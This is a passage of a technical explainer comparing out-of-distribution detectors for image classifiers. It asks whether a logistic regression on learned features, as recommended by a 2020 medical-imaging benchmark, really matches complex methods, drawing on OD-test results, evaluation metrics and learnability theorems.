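# Whether a simple binary classifier on learned features can match complex out-of-distribution detectors

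## What an out-of-distribution detector does and what counts as a simple one

An out-of-distribution detector runs alongside a machine-learning model and flags inputs unlike the model's training data. A classifier always returns an answer, even when an input fits none of its classes. A network that tells cats from dogs will label a photograph of an airplane as one or the other, sometimes with high confidence. If a detector flags the photograph, the system can withhold the prediction or pass the case to a person. Researchers have published hundreds of papers on the problem, proposing methods that range from one line of arithmetic on the network's output to generative models that must be trained separately.

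Cao, Huang and colleagues compared detectors for medical images in *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (2020). They found that a binary classifier trained on features the diagnostic network had already learned had the best average accuracy, and they recommended it as the default method for medical images. How well that result generalizes depends on what data the simple method is given, which detectors it is compared with, and which outliers are used for testing, all of which differ between studies.

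### A chest X-ray classifier and its outliers

One network in that benchmark reads frontal chest X-rays and predicts ten conditions. Frontal X-rays from the same collection that show those conditions are in-distribution (ID) because they come from the distribution that supplied the training data. Inputs from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD), and each one is called an outlier. A photograph of a cat or an X-ray of a wrist is far-OOD for this network. A frontal chest X-ray of a collapsed lung is near-OOD if the developers left that condition out of the training data, because it resembles the ID images in everything except the disease.

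Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define OOD formally in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about forty detectors. A distribution is OOD if, for any percentage below 100, some region contains more than that percentage of its probability and practically none of the ID distribution's. Both distributions are over pairs of an input and its correct label, so a collapsed-lung X-ray whose label never occurs in the training data counts as OOD even if the image looks ordinary. The detector receives only the image, so an input can be OOD by this definition and still be very hard to recognise as such.

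A side view of the chest, or a blurred frontal view, is harder to classify as ID or OOD. The possible diagnoses stay the same and only the appearance changes, which researchers call covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues count such images as ID, since a good classifier should recognise a blurry dog as a dog. Cao and colleagues want the detector to reject them as incorrectly prepared. In *OpenMIBOOD*, a later medical benchmark, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) also label them covariate-shifted ID data but argue that a medical detector should be able to tell them apart from ordinary ID images. Flagging the same blurred X-ray can therefore count as a false alarm in one study and a correct detection in another.

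The division between near-OOD and far-OOD also varies by benchmark. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues sorted the outlier datasets by content. For ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, they found content too ambiguous and sorted the datasets by how well existing detectors performed on them, so "far-OOD" there partly means that a dataset was easy for those detectors.

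Most of the detectors below work on learned features. A deep network converts an image into numbers layer by layer, and the activations at its second-to-last layer form a vector $z = \phi(x)$. The last layer then takes a weighted sum of these numbers for each class $k$, which gives a score called a logit:

$$f_k(x) = w_k^\top z + b_k$$

Training pushes the network to learn features that separate the ID classes from each other. Many networks also learn some features that separate chest X-rays from other images, or known diseases from unknown ones, but training does not reward this.

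### Five scores and what each one needs

A detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Detectors differ in how they compute the score. Developers usually set the threshold so that 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, which requires no outlier data.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed what is now the softmax baseline. It scores an input by the highest class probability the network assigns:

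$$s(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

A low probability for the classifier's top class suggests an outlier. This probability is a poor measure of confidence, since a classifier of handwritten digits gave its top class an average probability of 91% on pure random noise. It works better for ranking inputs, as a real digit still scored higher than a noise image about 90% of the time.

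The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, uses the same logits and combines them differently:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, which can be left at 1, and a high energy suggests an outlier. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but lowers the energy by that constant. Energy therefore keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards and which tends to be higher for ID inputs. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the same network gives a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. The formula remains standard. *TriScore* (2026) starts from it but first subtracts each class's average logit, because some classes get large logits on ID data whatever the input.

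Mahalanobis distance leaves the logits aside and measures how far the features lie from those of the training data. In the version that Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) introduced in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \min_c \,(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)$$

The vector $\mu_c$ is the mean of the features in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ is a covariance matrix that all classes share. The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations along directions where the features usually vary more. For example, a deviation of 1 adds 1/4 to the score along a direction with variance 4, but adds 4 along a direction with variance 1/4.

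Computing the class means requires a class label for every training input. A second version uses no labels and fits one mean and one covariance to all the ID features together. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) use this version in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) reports that the label-free score did almost as well as the original.

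Both versions treat the features as roughly Gaussian. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a normality test on the features of each class and found that they fail it. Their alternative makes no assumption about shape. It scales every feature vector to length 1, stores those of the training set, and scores a new input by the distance to its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour:

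$$r_k(x) = \lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \bar z = z / \lVert z \rVert$$

They used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. Cao and colleagues also tested a method they call feature KNN, but it replaces logistic regression with a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it belongs with the methods that learn from example outliers.

The feature classifier is the method behind the 2020 recommendation. It is usually a logistic regression on the same vector $z$:

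$$p(\text{outlier} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top z + b)}}$$

Developers fit $w$ and $b$ to features labeled "ID" or "outlier", without using the disease labels. The classifier has as many parameters as one extra class on the network's last layer, so running it takes almost no computation.

| Detector | What it reads | Class labels | Example outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | Logits | Only to train the network | No |
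| Energy score | Logits | Only to train the network | No |
| Mahalanobis distance, by class | Features | Yes | No |
| Mahalanobis distance, label-free | Features | No | No |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Features, plus a stored training set | No | No |
| Feature classifier | Features | No | Yes |

In the textbook case where the ID features and the outlier features are both Gaussian with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best possible classifier is linear, with $w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{out}} - \mu_{\text{in}})$. Its log-odds equal half the difference between two squared Mahalanobis distances, one to the ID mean and one to the outlier mean, plus a constant. The outliers supply the second mean, and with it the direction in feature space that separates them from the ID data.

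Relying on $w$ is also a weakness, because the score changes only along that direction. If a new kind of outlier differs from the ID data along some other direction, the feature classifier will rate it as normal where a distance score would have flagged it. Whether this weakness outweighs the benefit of using $w$ in practice depends on how much the outliers in deployment resemble those in the training set.

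### Three methods that go by the same description

Cao and colleagues at one point describe their method as "a binary classifier on features trained on In data", where "In" means in-distribution (ID). This could mean either that the network learned its features from ID data and the classifier on top was also trained on outliers, or that the whole detector was trained only on ID data.

Their procedure shows that the first reading is correct. They trained the diagnostic network on ID images, then fitted the classifier to a separate set containing both ID images and outliers. The test outliers came from other datasets. Even the features did not come only from ID data, since the network started from weights trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs.

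A normal-only detector fits the other reading. Its developers fit it to ID data only, as with the label-free Mahalanobis distance or the nearest-neighbour distance. It can be just as simple as a logistic regression, but it is meant for cases where nobody can say in advance what the outliers will look like. A good result for a normal-only detector is therefore no evidence for the feature classifier, or vice versa.

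Some studies train a linear classifier on examples of the same kind of outliers they test it on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, call theirs an Oracle. They train it on ID features and features from one outlier dataset, then test it on held-out examples from the same two sources. They use the result as a proxy for the best that any feature-based detector could do on that dataset. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), a study of plant diseases, similarly adds an output class for known outliers and describes this as "an upper bound of sorts". These scores help evaluate the features, but a hospital could not build such a classifier to detect next year's unfamiliar disease because it has no examples to train on.

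The name "binary classifier" can also cause confusion because it is used for networks trained directly on images. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) tested one in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, training it to separate ID data from outliers without reusing the features of a network that had learned another task. A network with millions of adjustable weights can memorise far more of the peculiarities of its training outliers than a logistic regression can, so one may fail where the other does not.

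### What makes a detector complex

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) makes a common distinction between post-hoc detectors, which use the logits, distances or gradients of an already trained network, and methods that change how the network is trained. All the scores above are post-hoc. Detectors become more complex when developers add a second model, extra passes through the network, or a new round of training.

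The second model is often generative. An autoencoder learns to compress ID images and rebuild them, and a large rebuilding error suggests an outlier. Shafaei and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, which estimates the likelihood of an image from its pixels. Barkley and colleagues train a small diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise, on the features of a frozen network. Their method is complicated but takes little compute to run. The diffusion model has about 8 million parameters, trains in two minutes on one graphics processor, and adds about 5.4 milliseconds per input when used with a language model of 4 billion parameters.

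*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduced ODIN, a detector whose main addition is the use of input gradients. ODIN computes how each pixel affects the top class probability and nudges every pixel in the direction that raises it. It then runs the altered image through the network again with a high temperature in the softmax. The nudge tends to raise the score of ID images more than that of outliers. ODIN requires a backward pass and a second forward pass for every input.

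Lee and colleagues add a similar gradient step to the Mahalanobis distance and combine distances from many layers, using weights from a logistic regression on validation samples. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, the plain formula detected 54.5% of the outliers at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. Adding the gradient step raised this to 92.3%, and using both additions raised it to 96.4%. "Mahalanobis" in a table of results can refer to any of these versions, so the significance of a simple classifier beating it depends on which version was used.

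The additions have settings that someone has to tune, often with outliers, so a method may have benefited from outliers even if its formula doesn't use them. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset to choose ODIN's temperature and the size of its nudge to the input. Zhang and colleagues list ODIN and Lee's method among earlier work that chose its settings on test samples, and they created separate validation outliers to avoid this.

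Ensembles take several times the work of a single network. One that Shafaei and colleagues tested averages the predictions of five separately trained networks. Other methods retrain the diagnostic network itself. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, for example, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) train a network to be uncertain on a large set of example outliers. Outlier exposure and the feature classifier both learn from outliers, so comparing them can show how much retraining helps. When the feature classifier is compared with a normal-only detector, a win is harder to interpret because the two differ in data as well as in complexity.

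### How researchers score a detector

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a randomly chosen ID input as more in-distribution than a randomly chosen outlier. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1, which many papers print as 50 and 100. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, it can be high even when the detector does poorly at a particular one. In one of Liang and colleagues' tests, the softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 95.3% but let through 34.7% of the outliers at the usual threshold.

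That second figure is FPR95, the share of outliers accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use the term this way. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich instead use it for the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of outliers. A paper's choice of "positive" class doesn't reliably show which definition it uses, because Gutbrod and colleagues treat outliers as positive but still set the threshold to accept 95% of ID inputs. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive.

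AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common outliers are. With outliers as the positive class, precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers, and recall is the share of outliers that are flagged. A random detector gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of outliers in the test set, so the number means little without that share. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a grammar tagger on the *Wall Street Journal* and then gave it tweets. The AUROC was 80%. The AUPRC was 98% with newspaper text as the positive class (chance would give 92%) and 41% with tweets as the positive class (chance would give 7.7%).

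Suppose the chest X-ray system receives 10,000 images, of which 100 are outliers. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 20%.

- Of the 9,900 ID images, the detector rejects 5%, which makes 495 false alarms.
- Of the 100 outliers, it accepts 20 and catches 80.
- Staff therefore see 575 alarms, and 80 of them, about 14%, are real.

The same detector looks much better on a typical test set. Cao and colleagues used as many outliers as ID images, and 94% of the alarms would be real in that mixture. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one outlier for every five ID inputs, so 76% would be real. Accuracy also depends on the proportion of outliers. A detector that never raises an alarm is 50% accurate on a balanced set and 99% accurate on the hospital's 10,000 images.

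Catching more outliers would hardly help the hospital at this threshold. Even if the detector caught all 100, only 17% of its alarms would be real, because the 495 false ones would remain. For half the alarms to be real with 80 outliers caught, the detector could reject at most 80 of the 9,900 ID images, so it would have to accept 99.2% of them. FPR95 doesn't measure how many outliers the detector catches at that threshold.

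## The three-dataset test, where a binary classifier failed on unseen outliers

Two years before the medical benchmark, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) tested detectors on small photographs and handwritten characters and found that a binary classifier did badly on new kinds of outlier. In *Does Your Model Know the Digit 6 Is Not a Cat?*, they argued that researchers were testing detectors too leniently and proposed a stricter procedure, OD-test. Shafaei and colleagues presented a revised version in 2019 as *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*.

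The usual test at the time used two datasets. For example, researchers would take CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as outliers, tune the detector on some images from each, and test it on other images from the same two sets. The detector was therefore tested only on the kind of outlier it had been tuned on. A deployed system may encounter other kinds, so OD-test adds a third dataset.

### How OD-test works

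1. Train the method on a source dataset, which supplies the ID data. For the softmax baseline, this means training an image classifier, which leaves only the threshold to choose.
2. Pick one outlier dataset and fit whatever remains open, so that the detector separates those outliers from held-out source images.
3. Freeze the detector and measure its accuracy on new source images mixed with images from a different outlier dataset.
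4. Repeat with every compatible combination and average the results.

Shafaei and colleagues used seven image collections and two kinds of random noise. The images ranged from greyscale digits of 784 pixels to colour photographs with 27,648 values each. They used six of the collections, one at a time, as the source. They resized outliers to match the source and removed classes that two datasets shared, such as the nine in both CIFAR-100 and TinyImagenet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

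This gave 46 pairs for the two-dataset test and 308 triplets for OD-test. The totals fit four sources with eight compatible outlier datasets each and two sources with seven, since 4 × 8 + 2 × 7 = 46 and 4 × (8 × 7) + 2 × (7 × 6) = 308. Order matters in the triplets because fitting on noise and testing on digits is a different experiment from the reverse.

Averaging over all triplets matters because some are much easier than others. A detector fitted to uniform noise may catch Gaussian noise because the two look alike. Shafaei and colleagues also found that differences in low-level image statistics were much easier to detect than differences in what the images show. Each test used equal numbers of ID images and outliers, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

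### From near perfect to 68%

The binary classifier was almost perfect on the two datasets it was trained on. When the outliers came from a third dataset, its accuracy averaged 68% with either network design Shafaei and colleagues tried, VGG-16 or ResNet-50. On a balanced test, accuracy is the average of the share of ID images accepted and the share of outliers caught. If the classifier still accepted nearly all ID images, as its first score suggests, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers.

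This classifier was a whole network trained on images, unlike the feature classifier that Cao and colleagues later recommended. The VGG-16 network for CIFAR-10 took up about 160 megabytes, or roughly 40 million weights at four bytes each. That gave it ample capacity to memorise incidental differences between two datasets, such as contrast or sharpness. It reached near-perfect accuracy after only a few passes through the training data.

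OD-test also included a method much closer to a feature classifier, a support vector machine (SVM) on the logits of the trained image network. An SVM finds the boundary with the widest margin between two classes. For a source with ten classes, its input is ten numbers per image, whereas a typical feature vector has hundreds or thousands. The SVM learned from the same single outlier dataset as the binary classifier.

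The SVM had a higher average accuracy than two more expensive methods that estimate a network's uncertainty. One was the ensemble of five networks. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same network seven times with random units switched off, and flags an image if the averaged prediction is spread over many classes. All three methods used the first outlier dataset, but to set very different numbers of parameters:

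| Detector | What the first outlier dataset helps set | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | A threshold | One pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | A threshold | Seven passes |
| Deep ensemble | A threshold | One pass through each of five networks |
| ODIN | A temperature, the size of the nudge and a threshold | Two forward passes and one backward |
| SVM on logits | A weight for each logit and an offset | One pass, plus the SVM |
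| Binary classifier | Every weight in a network | One pass through a separate network |

Shafaei and colleagues attribute the binary classifier's drop to overfitting, which they say complex models do easily in a two-dataset test. The more freedom a detector has to fit the training outliers, the more such a test can overstate its accuracy. A threshold can only be too high or too low, but a network can learn a rule that has nothing to do with outliers in general. A two-dataset test can therefore rank detectors in the wrong order as well as inflate their scores.

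Detectors with only a few adjustable settings can also depend heavily on the outliers used to choose those settings, so the number of settings is not the whole explanation. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on one outlier dataset at a time and tested them on all the others. The average AUROC of both methods varied widely with the choice of tuning dataset, even though the Mahalanobis detector had performed best in two-dataset tests. The paper was promoting a competing method with no such settings, but its measurements support the same conclusion as OD-test's.

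A badly placed threshold can also lower a detector's OD-test score. The detector sets its threshold using the first outlier dataset, so it can lose accuracy on the third even if it still ranks most outliers correctly. AUROC measures only the ranking, so an accuracy of 68% does not imply an AUROC of 0.68.

### Complex detectors also did poorly

More elaborate detectors did not work well on high-dimensional images either. ODIN, then the state of the art, was consistently the best method on these images, but average accuracies in that setting ranged from only about 60% to 78%.

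On the small greyscale images, simple methods did as well as any other. An SVM on the pixel distances from an image to its nearest training images matched or beat the other detectors. Even with a single neighbour, it beat the softmax baseline and the ensemble on average across all the sources. The SVM's accuracy fell quickly towards chance on larger and more varied images.

PixelCNN++, the generative model that estimates an image's likelihood, was among the most computationally demanding methods and sometimes did worse than random guessing. Its developers had used eight GPUs for five days to get their best CIFAR-10 result. An autoencoder with a threshold on its reconstruction error beat it on every source dataset. Shafaei and colleagues suspect that PixelCNN++ estimates likelihood well only near its training data, which would make it unreliable for detecting outliers.

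ResNet-50 classified the source images more accurately than VGG-16 on average, but the softmax baseline, the SVM on logits and ODIN all detected outliers better with VGG-16. The variety of the ID data seemed to matter more than image size. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of images and the same image size, yet most detectors did much worse when the source had a hundred classes instead of ten.

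These results cover small images, networks from before 2018 and training outliers from one dataset at a time. They show that a detector can have near-perfect accuracy on familiar outliers and still do poorly on new ones. They don't establish which detector is best in other settings. Cao and colleagues reused the code on medical images and found an almost opposite ranking.

### Why no detector can cover every possible outlier

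Shafaei and colleagues doubt that collecting more outliers and training the network to recognise a "none of the above" class can solve the problem in general. For a speech system that handles only English, "none" could mean every other language or every other sound. New kinds of input can still turn up however large the collection is, and covering more of them would take a much more complex model.

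Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved more generally that no method can guarantee better performance than chance without assumptions about which outlier distributions are relevant. A useful detector has to accept most ID inputs, and outliers may fall in the region it accepts. Example outliers help only if they provide information about the outliers the detector will later encounter.

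Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked what assumptions would be enough for a detector that learns from ID data alone. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the inputs are outliers. A rule $h$ makes errors on ID inputs at rate $R^{\text{in}}(h)$ and accepts outliers at rate $R^{\text{out}}(h)$, so its overall error, or risk, is

$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

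A learning algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ labelled ID examples and picks a rule from a set $H$. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets as close as desired to the best rule in $H$, given enough data:

$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[R^{\alpha}(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in H} R^{\alpha}(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0$$

The same bound $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every combination of ID distribution, outlier distribution and $\alpha$ under consideration. In ordinary supervised learning, an algorithm can meet the equivalent requirement for all distributions. Fang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do so for OOD detection, unless $H$ is so limited that all its rules classify the same inputs as outliers.

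One obstacle is overlap between ID images and outliers. Suppose that half of the ID X-rays look exactly like half of the outliers, and that a detector handles all the other images correctly. If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs are outliers, accepting the overlapping images gives an error of $\alpha/2$, and rejecting them gives $(1-\alpha)/2$. When 10% of inputs are outliers, accepting gives a 5% error and rejecting gives 45%. When 90% are outliers, the figures are reversed. We cannot determine $\alpha$ from ID data, so collecting more of them does not help us choose between accepting and rejecting.

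Fang and colleagues express this as a condition on the best achievable risk. A rule learned only from ID data can't depend on $\alpha$, the share of outliers, so its risk plotted against $\alpha$ is a straight line. When ID and OOD data overlap, the lowest possible risk is a bent line because the best rule changes as $\alpha$ grows, so no straight line can match it everywhere.

Using AUROC removes $\alpha$ from the calculation, but the difficulty remains. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved corresponding impossibility results for AUROC in an extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

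Detection can be unlearnable even without overlap. The 2022 theorem for this case uses the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in $H$ can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes supervised learning possible, but it is not enough for OOD detection if the rules can accept infinitely many inputs and each input is rejected by at least one rule.

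Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened this result and disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. Their counterexample uses a set of rules with a VC dimension of only 1, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If all the outliers sit at a single unknown number, one of these rules is perfect, but a finite ID sample rules out only the numbers it contains.

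They also proved that no algorithm trained on ID data alone can keep its expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for every pair of non-overlapping distributions, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of outliers. If 1% of a hospital's images are outliers, that limit is 0.99%. Accepting every image gives an error of 1%, so in the worst case such a detector is hardly better than no detector.

### When ID data can be enough

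The positive results all restrict which distributions can occur. Fang and colleagues showed that, for detectors based on fully connected networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, non-overlapping distributions are learnable with a suitable network if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but this helps little in practice because there are far too many possible images for a sample to cover. A greyscale image with 784 pixels and 256 brightness levels can take about $10^{1888}$ forms.

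A more useful result covers a finite number of ID distributions, which is closer to how researchers work with a few fixed datasets. If the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if a "compatibility" condition holds. This condition requires that, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error both on ID inputs and on every outlier distribution that might accompany them. For example, if the only possible outliers for a chest X-ray model are everyday photographs, a rule that accepts X-rays and rejects photographs meets this condition. If the outliers can include images identical to ID X-rays, no such rule exists.

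Fang and colleagues also proved that detection is learnable when the probability densities stay within fixed limits, some rule in $H$ makes no errors, and $H$ is not too rich. In this case and the previous one, the excess error can shrink at a rate close to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as much data.

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish between detection that is learnable eventually and detection for which a fixed sample size is enough across all the distributions considered. Their results assume that ID inputs and outliers do not overlap:

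| Further assumption | Learnable eventually? | Fixed sample size if the ID region has a known maximum width? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap wider than a known distance $\tau$ | Yes | Yes |
| ID or outlier density changes at a limited rate | Yes | Yes |
| ID region is convex, in two or more dimensions | No | No |
| ID region is convex and the ID distribution has a density | Yes | No |

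The method for the second row is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$. It accepts any input within $\tau$ of at least one training example and rejects all others. No outlier can be that close to an ID example, so the detector never accepts an outlier, and with more training data it covers more of the ID region. Fang and colleagues likewise found that nearest-neighbour detection works for far-OOD inputs if the input space is closed and bounded and the ID classes are learnable.

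Whether such a gap exists depends on how the detector represents its inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that the features of a suitably trained network may provide one, whereas distances between raw pixels were of little use for the larger images in OD-test. The detector also needs a value for $\tau$, which ID data alone cannot supply. Example outliers can help estimate it, but the estimate is useful only for detecting similar outliers.

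Near-OOD inputs are harder because they may overlap with the ID data. Fang and colleagues conclude that some near-OOD problems may be unlearnable and that no single algorithm will work everywhere, but they leave open which ones are feasible. Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer this question for densities that change at a limited rate. Their result allows ID inputs and outliers to lie arbitrarily close together, because such densities must be low near the boundary, so few inputs can fall there.

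## Medical images and the recommendation of a simple classifier

In 2020 Cao and colleagues reused the OD-test code on X-rays, retina photographs and tissue slides, and this time a binary classifier ranked first. This classifier was a logistic regression on the features of a diagnostic network, whereas the one that averaged 68% in OD-test was a whole network trained on images.

### Three reasons to reject a medical image

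Cao and colleagues grouped outliers into three types by why a clinic would want to reject them. The types are images unrelated to the system's task, badly prepared images of roughly the right subject, and images of diseases missing from the training data.

They ran four evaluations, each with its own diagnostic network:

| ID images | Unrelated images | Badly prepared images | Unseen conditions |
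|---|---|---|---|
| Frontal chest X-rays | Everyday images, noise, X-rays of bones | Other views of the chest | Four withheld conditions |
| Lateral chest X-rays | The same | Other views of the chest | Withheld conditions |
| Retina photographs | Everyday images, noise | Poor-quality or stray images | Glaucoma |
| Lymph-node tissue | Everyday images, noise, blood smears | Intestine and kidney tissue | None |

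The frontal X-rays come from a collection of 112,120 images that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) released with labels for 14 conditions. The network learned ten of them, and the other four served as unseen conditions. The retina photographs had grades from 0 to 4 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and Cao and colleagues reduced these grades to healthy or unhealthy.

Four of the unseen conditions are lung conditions withheld from the same NIH collection as the ID images, so little except the disease is different. The images of glaucoma, another unseen condition, come from a separate dataset, probably with other cameras and patients, so a detector could flag them without picking up any sign of glaucoma.

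### How Cao and colleagues built the feature classifier

1. Start from DenseNet-121, an image network with weights already trained on ImageNet. For greyscale X-rays, average the first layer's weights across the colour channels.
2. Replace the last layer and train the whole network on the diagnostic task, using ID images only.
3. Choose the training outliers. For unrelated images, draw three outlier datasets at random and keep the others for testing. For badly prepared images and unseen conditions, use one dataset for training and the rest for testing, then repeat with each dataset in turn.
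4. Mix the training outliers with an equal number of ID images and compute the network's features for each image. Fit the classifier on 80% of the mixture and use the remaining 20% to decide when to stop.
5. Test it on equal numbers of ID images and outliers from the other datasets. Run the whole experiment ten times with fresh samples.

DenseNet-121 produces 1,024 features at its second-to-last layer, so a logistic regression on them has 1,024 weights and an offset.

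Cao and colleagues compared this classifier with other methods, in three groups. The first ignores the diagnostic network and measures the distance from an image to its nearest training images. The second uses only the diagnostic network and includes the softmax baseline, ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector, an SVM on the logits and the feature classifier itself. The third needs an auxiliary model, usually an autoencoder. Gutbrod and colleagues count sixteen methods in all, eight post-hoc and eight with extra training.

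The auxiliary models required the most resources to set up. Cao and colleagues trained each autoencoder from scratch, using 12 layers to compress an image into 512 numbers. To save computation, they shrank every image for these models to 64 × 64 pixels, which could easily erase a small nodule. They also tried adversarially learned inference, which trains an encoder and a generator against a third network, but it improved so little on ordinary autoencoders that they used it only for frontal X-rays.

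ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector need no second model, but someone has to tune their settings, and ODIN also needs extra passes through the network for every image. The feature classifier requires one pass over the training outliers and an equal number of ID images, followed by a logistic regression that fits in seconds, so most of the effort goes into collecting the outliers.

### The best average, and chance level on unseen diseases

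The feature classifier had the highest average accuracy and AUPRC. The three best methods that used only the diagnostic network were more accurate than every method with an auxiliary model, except on retina photographs. Cao and colleagues recommended the feature classifier because it had the highest averages and is easy to implement.

Even simple methods had little difficulty detecting unrelated and badly prepared images. In the two chest X-ray evaluations, however, no method detected unseen diseases significantly better than chance. If every method is close to guessing in one category, that category barely affects the differences between their averages. The feature classifier's lead must therefore come mostly from images that a radiographer would also notice were wrong.

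The failure on unseen diseases has two possible causes. The network's features may lack the information needed to detect them, since training didn't reward the network for encoding diseases outside its ten. Or the features may contain that information, but training the classifier on one withheld disease doesn't teach it to detect the others. Learning to recognise a nodule, for example, wouldn't necessarily help it flag a collapsed lung. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the training disease always differed from the test disease.

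Cao and colleagues warned users of diagnostic tools to stay vigilant about images very close to the training distribution. They also suggested developing diagnostic methods that generalise to such cases, as an alternative to detecting them.

### Why the ranking nearly reversed

Poor tuning is unlikely to have caused the reversal, because both groups used the same code wherever their methods overlapped, and Cao and colleagues searched extensively for good settings for every method. They attributed the reversal to the data and the tasks. They also suspected that their classifier had benefited from training on three outlier datasets, whereas OD-test used one.

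The number of datasets could matter a great deal for unrelated images. The chest X-ray evaluations drew these images from nine sources: four collections of everyday photographs, three of small greyscale pictures (digits, letters and clothes), noise, and X-rays of bones. A random draw of three sources includes at least one photograph collection 88% of the time, against 44% for a draw of one. So the classifier had usually trained on some photographs before being tested on a new collection of them. After their own experiments, Shafaei and colleagues similarly recommended that the training outliers include the widest variety of anomalies available.

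This explanation doesn't cover the badly prepared images. In that case, the classifier was given one outlier dataset at a time, as in OD-test, and simple methods still did well.

Cao and colleagues also trained and tested each classifier within one category of outlier. A classifier tested on badly prepared images had learned from other badly prepared images, whereas in OD-test a detector might learn from noise and then be tested on photographs. A hospital's detector would receive all three kinds of outlier, so conditions there would be less favourable than in the medical benchmark.

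The frontal X-ray evaluation may have offered another shortcut. The ID images come from the NIH, but the other chest views come from PadChest, a separate collection. A classifier trained on one PadChest view could learn to recognise that collection's scanners or image processing and use them to flag the remaining views, without learning to distinguish the angle of the X-ray.

The two binary classifiers also differed in how much they could overfit. In OD-test, every weight of a network could adapt to the training outliers. In the medical benchmark, the features were fixed before the classifier was trained on any outliers, and only about a thousand weights remained to fit. This restriction seems likely to have helped the classifier generalise, but neither study tested that. A direct test would train both kinds of classifier on the same outliers and compare them on new ones.

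Distances between raw pixels worked only on the smallest images in OD-test, so Shafaei and colleagues proposed replacing the pixels with a learned representation. The autoencoder representations they tried were no better than pixels, but they did not run the nearest-neighbour method on the features of the trained image classifier.

Finally, the medical tasks probably handicapped ODIN, the best method on OD-test's larger images. The retina and lymph-node networks choose between two classes. With two logits, the highest softmax probability is

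$$\max_k p_k = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|f_1 - f_2|}}$$

so the softmax baseline depends on a single number, the gap between the logits. ODIN alters the image and rescales the logits, but its score still reduces to one gap. The feature classifier reads all 1,024 features. This too is an inference, although a larger benchmark five years later found the same weakness in scores that rely on logits.

### OpenMIBOOD and its 24 detectors

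Gutbrod and colleagues built OpenMIBOOD in 2025 from 14 datasets, which they arranged around three diagnostic tasks.

- **Cells:** A network sorts small crops from breast-cancer slides into dividing cells, lookalikes and everything else. The near-OOD data show other cancers, some of them in dogs. The far-OOD data show cells from other kinds of medical test.
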